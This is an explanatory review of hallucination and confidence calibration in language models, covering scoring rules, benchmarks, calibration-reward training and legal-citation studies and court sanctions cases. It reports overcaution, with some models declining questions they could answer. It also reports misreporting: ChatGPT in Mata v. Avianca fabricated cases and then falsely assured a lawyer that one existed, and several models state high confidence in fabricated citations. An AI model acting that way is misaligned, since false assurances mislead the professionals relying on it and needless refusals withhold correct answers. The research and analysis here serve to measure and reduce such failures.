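Kalai and colleagues dispute the view, held by some researchers, that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Their lower bound on hallucination applies only to pretrained models that remain calibrated. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. This shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but such a program would be of little use as an assistant. The example doesn't show whether a model that answers a wide range of questions can tell which ones to decline.

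The scoring rule doesn't settle that question, because it works only if the model's confidence reflects its chance of being right. If a model gives a wrong answer a 95% probability, that answer will pass a threshold of 75%. Simhi and colleagues found such errors even on questions that the models could otherwise answer. The four frontier models also made confident errors. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all of them had negative scores without the filter, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

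Web search would supply many missing facts, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. In practice, people also rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty for wrong answers are closer to real use in this respect. They also acknowledge that classifying every response as correct, incorrect or abstained does not account for hedged answers such as "I would guess", or for some errors being worse than others.

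The claim that accuracy leaderboards make hallucinations persist is plausible but largely untested. The experiment shows which scores would favor the filter, but not what developers did in training. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, even though most leaderboards gave no credit for declining. This suggests that the pressure to guess is not overwhelming. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also reports significantly fewer hallucinations in GPT-5, though they still occur.

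### A test that subtracts the errors

One benchmark that does penalize wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty. Each has one short answer, such as a date, a name or a section number. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two of the resulting measures are

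$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of 36 models, at 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation.

A year later, the scores are far higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, drops questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this version at its highest effort setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest hallucination rates, about 4%.

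A hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of its denominator, so it is not the share of all a model's answers that are wrong. Fable gets 79 answers in 100 right and has a net score of 67, which means 12 are wrong and the other 9 are abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or about 57% (51 to 63%, allowing for rounding in the two published scores). Of the 91 answers that are fully right or wrong, only 12 are wrong, which is 13%.

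In a more extreme case from the 2025 results, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%. But GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku only 16%, so the answers they gave were about equally reliable, with 44% of GPT-5's right and 42% of Haiku's. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the current leaderboard, at 8%. If it got 5% of the questions right, about 60% of its answers would still be wrong. Hallucination rates are a fair way to compare reliability only when the models have similar accuracy.

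### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

If training causes part of the problem, different rewards might reduce it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and others at MIT, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With v equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = v - (q - v)^2$$

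A correct answer with full confidence earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. That highest average is p², which grows with p, so the model also earns more by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

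*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the squared penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty would also reward honest confidence, but it has no upper limit. If the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt would earn about −0.31 on average under the logarithmic penalty. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would do better by not trying. Under the squared penalty, the honest attempt would earn 0.09 on average.

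According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR substantially improved it and kept accuracy high on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. RLCR also did better than classifiers trained afterwards to score the answers.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from Kalai's threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, stating a randomly chosen t in each prompt and applying the matching penalty. The training failed to make the model's abstentions depend much on t, and the model declined too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

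They then had the model state its confidence and left the decision to a program, which would withhold the answer if the confidence was below t. To get a single reward, they averaged the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^q (2v - 1)\, dt + \int_q^1 (2t - 1)\, dt = 2qv - q^2$$

The first integral covers thresholds at which the program shows the answer, and the second covers thresholds at which it abstains. The result equals the RLCR reward. The researchers also tried using a critic's prediction of the reward as the confidence score. The critic is a second network that learns to make this prediction during training.

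The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, which is unlike anything in this training. It uses a smoothed calibration error that doesn't depend on bins.

| Model | Maths: right | Maths: AUROC | Maths: calibration error | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
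| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | – | – | – |
| After training on stated confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| Using the critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 3.1% | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

On mathematics, the gains in calibration are large and accuracy doesn't fall. Ordinary reinforcement learning also improved calibration a little, so the damage described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* doesn't always occur.

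Part of the improvement carried over to factual questions, even though the model was trained only on mathematics. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge, and the higher AUROC partly supports this. But the trained model was still badly overconfident. With a cut-off at 50% confidence, the program would have made the right choice (showing a correct answer or withholding a wrong one) on 54% of the SimpleQA questions. Since only 5.8% of the model's answers were correct, at most about 11% of the answers shown could have been right. To rely on the 50% mark for factual questions, a developer would first have to train or recalibrate the model on such questions.

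### What it means when a model answers

A model's decision to answer is a signal of confidence that every user can see. It is informative if the model is right more often on the questions it chooses to answer than when it must answer them all. Kalai and colleagues tested both conditions on SimpleQA, which allows this comparison. The last column gives the accuracy of the answers that passed the two-answer filter.

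| Model | Questions declined | Right if told always to guess | Right when it chose to answer | Right when its two answers agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 71% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 50% | 53% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 4% | 49% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 46% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 22% | 43% | – |
| o4-mini | 3% | 20% | 21% | – |

Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and o4-mini answered nearly every question, so a user who got an answer learned almost nothing about whether it was correct beyond the model's general accuracy. GPT-5-mini was the most selective. Its answers were about twice as likely to be right as if it had answered every question, and it would have got only about 9% of the questions it declined right. Even so, more than half of its answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions and would have got roughly a quarter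 of those right, so users missed more correct answers because of its caution.

For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, asking twice revealed far more about whether an answer was correct than the model's decision to answer did, but it also led to more abstentions. The filter withheld about half of Grok's answers, including some correct ones.

For the models of late 2026, AA-Omniscience gives a rougher picture. About 13% of Fable 5.2's answers are wrong. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Fable's rate is similar, at 57%, but the two models' answers would be about equally reliable only if Astra's accuracy were as high as Fable's. Fable holds the three highest net scores on the leaderboard, the lowest of which is 64, so Astra scores no higher than that. With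 a 59% hallucination rate, its accuracy can then be at most about 78%, and at least 14% of its answers are probably wrong. If its accuracy were 60%, 28% of its answers would be wrong.

The same reasoning puts Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy at 66% or less, well below Fable's, but the answers it gives are still likely to be wrong less often. With a 4% hallucination rate, between 2% and 6% of them would be wrong if its accuracy were anywhere from 40% to 66%. The hallucination rate depends on the settings, though, since Artificial Analysis measured 11% for the same model at high effort in October.

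These error rates should be lower for everyday questions, because the test questions were chosen to be difficult and the models answered them without search. Fable would be more useful to someone who can check its answers, since it gives more correct ones. Someone who has to act on answers without checking them would probably do better with Gemini 4 at the more cautious settings, but would need another source for the questions it declines to answer.

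## How confidence signals perform on legal and regulatory questions

Trivia and mathematics are convenient for testing confidence because each question has one accepted answer, but the right answer to a legal question often depends on several conditions. If someone asks how soon a company must report a data breach, "72 hours" is right only if the applicable law sets that deadline, is still in force and covers the breach. How well confidence predicts correctness in law therefore depends on which of these conditions the grader checks.

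### What makes a legal answer correct

An answer that relies on a legal authority, such as a statute or court decision, must meet at least five conditions. The Saudi examples in the table come from *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026), a study of the GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law.

| Condition | An answer that fails it |
| --- | --- |
| The authority exists | Cites Article 57 of the Saudi law, which has 43 articles |
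| It says what the answer claims | Cites Article 34(2) of the GDPR for a 48-hour deadline |
| It is in force | Relies on Article 32 of the Saudi law, which an amendment repealed |
| It comes from the right jurisdiction and level | Says the Saudi law itself sets a 72-hour deadline, which appears only in the implementing regulations |
| It supports the conclusion | Cites Article 33 of the GDPR correctly, but ignores its exception for low-risk breaches |

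In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the citation errors in real court filings into five kinds: cases that don't exist, a case name attached to another case's reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated content.

Automatic graders often check only whether a cited legal authority exists, and even this check can be wrong. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, collected 400 answers to Ukrainian legal questions from four models and looked up every cited statute article in a database built from court decisions. With an early version of the database, 15 to 21% of the citations seemed to be invented. With a much larger version built ten weeks later, only about 0.1 to 1% of the same citations did. All 54 citations that the early version rejected but the larger one accepted named real articles.

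A grading error of this size also distorts measured calibration. If a model gave 95% confidence that each article existed, it would look overconfident by 10 to 16 points when graded against the small database and slightly underconfident against the large one. Neither database can show whether an article supports the claim it is cited for. Ovcharov also couldn't tell whether one citation missing from the large database was a repealed provision or an invention.

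### Questions without an agreed answer

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers are right. It can't be measured on questions that competent lawyers would answer differently and no court has settled, because there is no agreed answer to score the model against. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, points out that comparing a model with human lawyers doesn't solve this, because each lawyer may give a different answer and several may be viable.

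Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, created 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names. For each question, they asked three models 20 times which party should win, with the temperature set to 0 to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

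| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers in each pair came from different runs and gave the arguments different weight. Such disagreement is useful to a lawyer because it shows that both sides have a reasonable argument.

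Claude's consistency is harder to interpret. It gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine in ten questions, but agreed with the court only slightly more than half the time. If the court's decision counts as correct, agreement among Claude's samples overstated its accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points. But that standard is debatable here, since a single changed vote would have reversed the decision.

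The questions on which answers changed also tended to differ between the models. The correlations between the models' stability were only 0.12 to 0.18, so whether an answer changes depends more on the particular model than on how contested the question is. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which examines whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal terms, also reports unstable answers.

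A model's confidence can be calibrated on legal questions that have a recorded outcome, such as which party a court ruled for. The confidence is then a forecast of the court's decision, so a calibrated 55% would not mean that the legal argument is 55% correct.

### Confidence about American case law

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large study of how often language models get the law wrong. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of US federal courts and asked four models more than 800,000 questions. The 14 tasks ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating its central holding (the legal rule it established). On the tasks with a reference answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

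The researchers couldn't get token probabilities for three of the models, so they measured confidence as the share of ten randomly sampled answers that matched the model's most likely answer.

All four models were overconfident. The last column shows the calibration error after the researchers rescaled the confidence using graded answers.

| Model | Calibration error | After rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
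| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 | 0.421 | 0.035 |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's errors are more likely to mislead users. They may be right, but PaLM 2 was well calibrated partly because its accuracy was so low. When asked for the citations of appeals court cases, it was wrong at least 99.9% of the time, with a calibration error of at most 0.010. Its samples must almost never have matched its main answer, so its confidence was near 0, like its accuracy. GPT-4, given a few worked examples, got about half of these citations right and had a calibration error of 0.138.

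GPT-4's confidence was much more misleading on questions about who wrote a Supreme Court opinion. It was wrong 80% of the time, yet its samples matched its main answer about 64% of the time on average. The models tended to name the same few justices, so repeating the question often produced the same wrong answer.

After rescaling, Llama 2's confidence never rose above 0.3, so a user who accepted only answers scored as more likely right than wrong would have accepted none. The researchers didn't report an AUROC.

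For the hardest tasks, such as stating a case's holding, the researchers had no reference answers and didn't treat agreement between sampled answers as a substitute. They counted an error only when two sampled answers contradicted each other, because at least one had to be false. Two matching answers can both be false, so the true error rates could be higher than the measured ones.

The models were much more accurate on well-known material. They did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases, and within the Supreme Court cases they erred much less often on the most prominent tenth.

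### The same questions about two laws

Alrajeh's July 2026 study shows the effect of familiarity more directly, because it uses similar questions about a famous law, the GDPR, and a less familiar Saudi one. There are 60 questions on each law, each in Arabic and English. For each law, 24 questions ask which article governs a subject, and 18 ask whether a named article covers a subject, with the wrong article named in half of them. The other 18 are traps that ask for an article that doesn't exist.

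In some trap questions, the model was asked which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, when the deadline is only in the regulations. Others were about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law doesn't, or about the repealed Article 32. The prompt always let the model reply that no such article exists or that it was unsure, so it never had to make one up.

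Alrajeh tested two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off. Because of limits on free use, the study collected only 372 of the planned 720 responses, including just 55 from Gemini. The questions came in random order, so the missing responses should widen the margins of error without biasing the comparison between the two laws.

| Model | GDPR: right article found | Saudi law: right article found | GDPR: fabricated citations, all questions | Saudi law: fabricated citations, all questions |
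| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

Citing a real article that governs something else also counts as "fabricated." The language of the question made no consistent difference, so a compliance officer in Riyadh would gain little by asking in English.

These models did well on the GDPR questions. They nearly always found the right article and recognised 89% of the traps, so a confident claim that Article 34(2) sets a 48-hour deadline would be an unusual mistake for them. On the Saudi traps, they abstained correctly only half the time. They did worst when the deadline was in the regulations, where six of nine responses cited an article of the law instead.

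The models' stated confidence was almost as high for fabricated citations as for correct responses, averaging 0.91 and 0.95. Of the 90 fabrications, 91.1% had a confidence of 0.8 or more, so a filter that rejected everything below 0.8 would have let through about 82 of them.

Stated confidence averaged 0.84 across all wrong responses. Since fabrications averaged 0.91, the other errors, such as needless abstentions and wrong yes-or-no answers, must have averaged roughly 0.7. Stated confidence therefore carried some information about errors, but least about fabrications, which would be the most likely to end up in a compliance document.

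The law a question concerned predicted whether the answer was correct much better than the model's stated confidence did. By a rough calculation from the published rates, ranking every GDPR response above every Saudi one would give an AUROC of about 0.8, without any information from the model. Alrajeh doesn't report an AUROC for stated confidence, so the two can't be compared exactly. Users can see which law a question concerns, so they might reasonably trust an answer about the GDPR much more than one about Saudi law, even when the same model states the same confidence in both.

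The wrong article numbers were also hard to spot. On the Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. A reader who knew the GDPR might have noticed if the models had used its article number for a right missing from the Saudi law, but they never did.

The study used one annotator and covered two laws, and it didn't test stronger paid models or models with search. Those models may well do better on the Saudi law. Still, the results show that good performance on one data-protection law doesn't carry over to another.

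### When none of the listed authorities is right

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a similar failure on newer models in October 2026. He used CaseHOLD, in which a model reads a passage from a US court opinion and chooses the holding that the court attributed to a cited case. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. He also gave every question a sixth option stating that none of the holdings applied.

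He compared chat models with "decision models", a type introduced in September 2026. Decision models are built on language models but return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text. The AUROC in the table measures how well the probability of "none" separates questions with no correct holding among the options from questions that have one.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was listed | AUROC of "none" |
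| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (chat) | 37.8% | 4.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna (chat) | 67.1% | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (chat) | 81.1% | 2.6% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 85.6% | 2.1% | – |
| Jev (decision) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.784 |
| pplx-decider (decision) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.887 |

Gemini chose the right holding 88% of the time on the ordinary version of the test. When some questions left out the right holding, only about 76% of the holdings it chose were right. A lawyer's search can also miss the right case, so tests that always list the right answer overstate how accurate the model would be in practice.

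The decision models' probabilities contained useful information that their default answers did not reflect. When no holding was right, Pplx-decider still chose one more than half the time, although its probability of "none" separated these questions well from those with a right holding. A user could catch more of these errors by lowering the cut-off for abstaining. At the same rate of needless abstention, though, Pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the questions without a right holding, compared with 62.2% for Gemini, the best chat model.

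When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The share counted as correct hardly changed, though it appears to include questions the system sent to a person when no listed holding was right.

Training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 similar questions with known answers reduced its calibration error, based on token probabilities, from 0.504 to 0.023. It also raised the model's AUROC from 0.658 to 0.889 for detecting when the correct holding was missing. The trained model still chose a holding in 38% of the questions where none was right.

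These results come mostly from inexpensive models at their lowest reasoning settings. Demir also tested only one way for a legal authority to be missing, and others, such as a case that has since been overruled, might be harder to detect.

### Probes on court decisions

Some of the highest scores for any confidence signal on legal material come from probes. In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation and whether the Supreme Court of India had accepted an appeal. The models were right only 54 to 61% of the time. Probes then predicted which answers were right, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85 and at best about 0.95.

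On the Indian cases, Llama 3.1 8B was right 54.8% of the time. A probe flagged 85% of its wrong answers as wrong, but also 34% of its right ones. When the system withheld the flagged answers, it answered only 43% of the cases, and 84.5% of those answers were right.

An AUROC of 0.95 would normally allow a better trade-off. That score came from held-out cases in the training collection, while the 84.5% came from a separate test set with a different mix of outcomes. The probe probably lost some accuracy on the test set, even though both sets are parts of the same dataset. The researchers didn't test whether a probe trained on one court's cases works on the other's.

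The high scores may also have a simpler explanation. On a yes-or-no question, someone who can tell whether the model's answer is right also knows the right answer. The probes learned from thousands of cases with known outcomes, so they may have learned to predict the outcomes rather than recognise the model's mistakes. Reversing the answers the probe flagged raised Llama's accuracy to 74.9%, which would also happen if the probe were good at predicting outcomes. A classifier trained directly on the case texts would help separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

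Either way, such a probe could help an organisation that sorts many similar cases, has past decisions to train it on and runs an open model.

### Retrieval and citation checking

Legal research tools usually search a collection of laws and cases, then have a model write an answer from what they find. This should help with unfamiliar laws, since the model doesn't have to remember them. But in a preregistered study by Magesh and others (2025), which Demir cites, commercial tools of this kind, some of them marketed as hallucination-free, still hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries.

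Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight legal RAG systems on the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. They split each answer into separate claims and checked them. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the law. GPT-5 with a keyword search did best overall. The 8% figure is doubtful, however, because they report contradicted claims in 17% of answers for the same system and law, which should be impossible if contradicted claims also count as unsupported.

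The same system's GDPR answers contained about 18 claims each. On average, only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported, but 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. With a search based on meaning instead of keywords, the share of GPT-5's GDPR answers with an unsupported claim rose to 36%.

Models do much better when they have the right document and a single claim to check. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of recent decisions from New York's highest court, along with claims that the text supported, contradicted or didn't address. The best models classified up to 97% of 3,396 claims correctly. Claims that the decision didn't address were harder to classify than claims it contradicted, and accuracy dropped most when claims included plausible references to cases the decision never cited.

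Newer models don't always produce more reliable citations from memory. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, meaning that the case didn't exist or the name and reference didn't match. The share fell to 1.2% for the best GPT-4o version in 2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document, and the count of hallucinations leaves out real cases that don't support the claim they're cited for.

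None of these studies measured how confident the strongest models of late 2026 were in their legal answers when they could use search. AA-Omniscience includes law questions, but the models answer them without search. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested whether models with search tools could find citation errors planted in excerpts from real briefs.

| System | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | F1 |
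| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with the researchers' search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that were real errors) and recall (the share of errors flagged). Claude Code had the best F1 but missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 missed fewer, but most of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering. Missing records also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free case database, didn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 searched further and flagged 25%.

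In practice, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags, because the researchers planted errors in about a quarter of the citations. If only 7% of citations were wrong, as with GPT-5.1, and Claude Code missed errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the test, more than half of its flags would be false alarms. About 97% of the unflagged citations would be correct, compared with 93% of all citations.

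## Should a confident answer count as evidence in legal and regulatory work?

In Liu and colleagues' test, the system with the best overall score missed more than a third of the planted citation errors, so software can't yet take over the checking of a legal document. A busy professional might be tempted to let the model's confidence decide which answers need a check at all. The argument against doing so has four premises:

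1. Professionals usually see only the wording of an answer and, if they ask, the model's stated confidence.
2. Where the model is weak, these barely change the odds that the answer is right.
3. The resulting errors are hard to spot by reading.
4. The person who signs a document answers for every statement in it.

A confident answer can't replace checking the source, but someone can still use confidence to choose what to check first.

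### What the professional sees

Most users of commercial models can't get hidden states, and many can't get token probabilities. Some may not know that they are relying on a model's memory. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a court decision that doesn't exist. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Readers of such a response get fluent sentences and a case name, usually with no measure of confidence.

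Some people have asked the model itself whether its answer is correct. In the best-known case, the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief and got back several made-up court decisions. He later asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese*, was real, and got the reply that it "does indeed exist" and could be found in the main legal databases.

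It isn't clear that ChatGPT's reassurance misled the lawyer. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real before giving the cases to the court. He later said he had asked only after the judge ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, when he already suspected the case was fake. The judge found that the shifting accounts damaged his credibility. The lawyer had also searched for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. Regardless of when he asked, ChatGPT's answer was useless as a check because ChatGPT had made up the case.

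The premise is true of usual practice, but it has exceptions. A legal team has better evidence than the premise implies if it compares repeated answers, trains a probe on an open model or uses a decision model.

### How far a confident report shifts the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds of a claim. For a citation that is either correct or fabricated, and a report of high confidence,

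$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{fabricated} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{fabricated})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{fabricated})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often correct citations come with the report to how often fabricated ones do. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

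In Alrajeh's study of two data-protection laws, 91.1% of fabricated citations came with a stated confidence of 0.8 or more. Even if every correct citation also reached 0.8, a score that high would multiply the odds that a citation is correct by only about 1.10 (the likelihood ratio, 1/0.911). At most, this would raise the probability from 50% to 52.3%, from 10% to 10.9%, or from 90% to 90.8%.

The 91.1% is based on only 90 fabrications, so the true share could be several points lower. At 83%, near the bottom of the usual 95% interval, the ratio could reach 1.2 and the even chance could rise to 54.5%. The bound also treats all stated confidence of 0.8 or more as one category. A stated 0.99 might be stronger evidence than a stated 0.85, but testing that would require comparing the individual numbers.

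A similar calculation works for confident wording. Zhou and colleagues found that 95% of answers to ordinary prompts were plain statements, with no words expressing certainty or doubt. If half of 100 such answers are right, and the five that do express certainty or doubt are all wrong, which is the most favourable case for plain statements, then all 50 right answers and 45 of the 50 wrong ones are plain statements. The likelihood ratio of a plain statement is therefore 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

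The premise must be limited to areas where the model is weak. In Alrajeh's study, a confident answer about the GDPR was probably right, but mainly because the models were generally accurate on that law. A user who ignored the stated confidence would have estimated almost the same chance that the answer was right. The reasoning models in Kumaran's tests gave more informative confidence figures, which would change that estimate more if they were as informative on legal questions.

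### Errors that look like good work

In *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two High Court judges in London considered two cases in which lawyers had used, or may have used, AI and put false material before a court. They warned that the tools' responses may contain "confident assertions that are simply untrue". One document in a homelessness case cited a decision called *El Gendi*, which doesn't exist. The reference number given for it belongs to a case about a charity's business rates.

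In a blog post about the fake citations in that case, Green (2025) explains why a lawyer wouldn't have found them odd. Every defendant was a London council, as one would expect in a housing case. The councils' names appeared in three different styles, as they do in real reports. The case names had the right form for the court that hears such claims, and the numbering was plausible.

The same document also misstated the Housing Act, claiming that it requires a council to house someone who has asked for a review. The Act says that the council "may" do so. A reader who doesn't know the section by heart has no reason to doubt the claim.

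Misquotation can be even harder to notice because the cited case is real. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, an American appeals court, found three quotations in a lawyer's brief that appeared in none of the cited sources. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence. The judges first suspected AI use because of the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", which pointed to the AI tool in the legal database Westlaw. They found the false quotations later, when they studied the brief closely.

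Doughty Street Chambers' *Ayinde principles and AI hallucinations at the UKIPO* describes a dispute at the UK Intellectual Property Office in which one party cited only real cases, but three of the quotations weren't in the decisions. The commentary suggests AI may have been responsible and calls such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. Someone who checks only that each case exists will miss them.

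In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that the papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Many reviewers probably never looked up the references, though, so this doesn't show how many a careful reader would catch.

Careful reading sometimes exposes an invented decision. When the Southern District of New York judge ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to produce the invented decisions, ChatGPT's text of *Varghese* turned out to be "gibberish". The claimant's first name changed partway through, and the text stopped without a conclusion. But those flaws were in the supposed opinion, while the brief contained only a name, a reference and some quotations. The airline's lawyers exposed the fakes by trying to look them up.

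Court cases can't show how often readers miss an error, because a case becomes known only after somebody has caught one.

### What the signer answers for

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The judge in *Mata* pointed out that a merely incorrect statement of law doesn't break this rule. The fourth premise is therefore slightly too strong, because signers are responsible for making a reasonable inquiry, and an honest mistake after a proper check may be excusable.

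This correction strengthens the argument against relying on confidence. A lawyer who reads "95%" in a chat window has learned something about the model but has not yet checked the law. In *Mata*, the judge also sanctioned the lawyer who signed the brief but had not written it. That lawyer had read it for "flow" and grammar without opening any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

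In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026), the New York Appellate Division rejected a lawyer's defence that most of his citations were accurate. It was the first appeal in the state about sanctions for misusing generative AI. The lawyer, who represented a homeowner, had submitted at least 23 fabricated authorities in five filings, more than half of them after the bank had pointed out the problem. He estimated at the hearing that 90% of his citations were accurate. The court said that even if this were true, it was "simply unacceptable by any measure of candor", and fined him $5,000 for the fabrications. At 90% accuracy, a brief with ten citations has a 65% chance of containing at least one inaccurate citation if the errors are independent.

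The same judges noted that courts may punish a fake citation even when the legal principle it supports is accurate. So even if a model's confidence perfectly showed whether its legal conclusion was right, a lawyer couldn't use it to determine whether the citation was safe to file.

The lawyer in *Farris* had used a specialist tool instead of a public chatbot and worked on its draft for six hours. The judges held that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". They removed him from the case, refused him payment for the appeal and sent their opinion to the chief judge for possible discipline. Other penalties have been smaller. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for submitting an unverified AI-drafted brief and being less than forthcoming when explaining it. The law firm Kegler Brown concludes from two recent appeals that the courts agree on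 the duty to verify but differ on sanctions.

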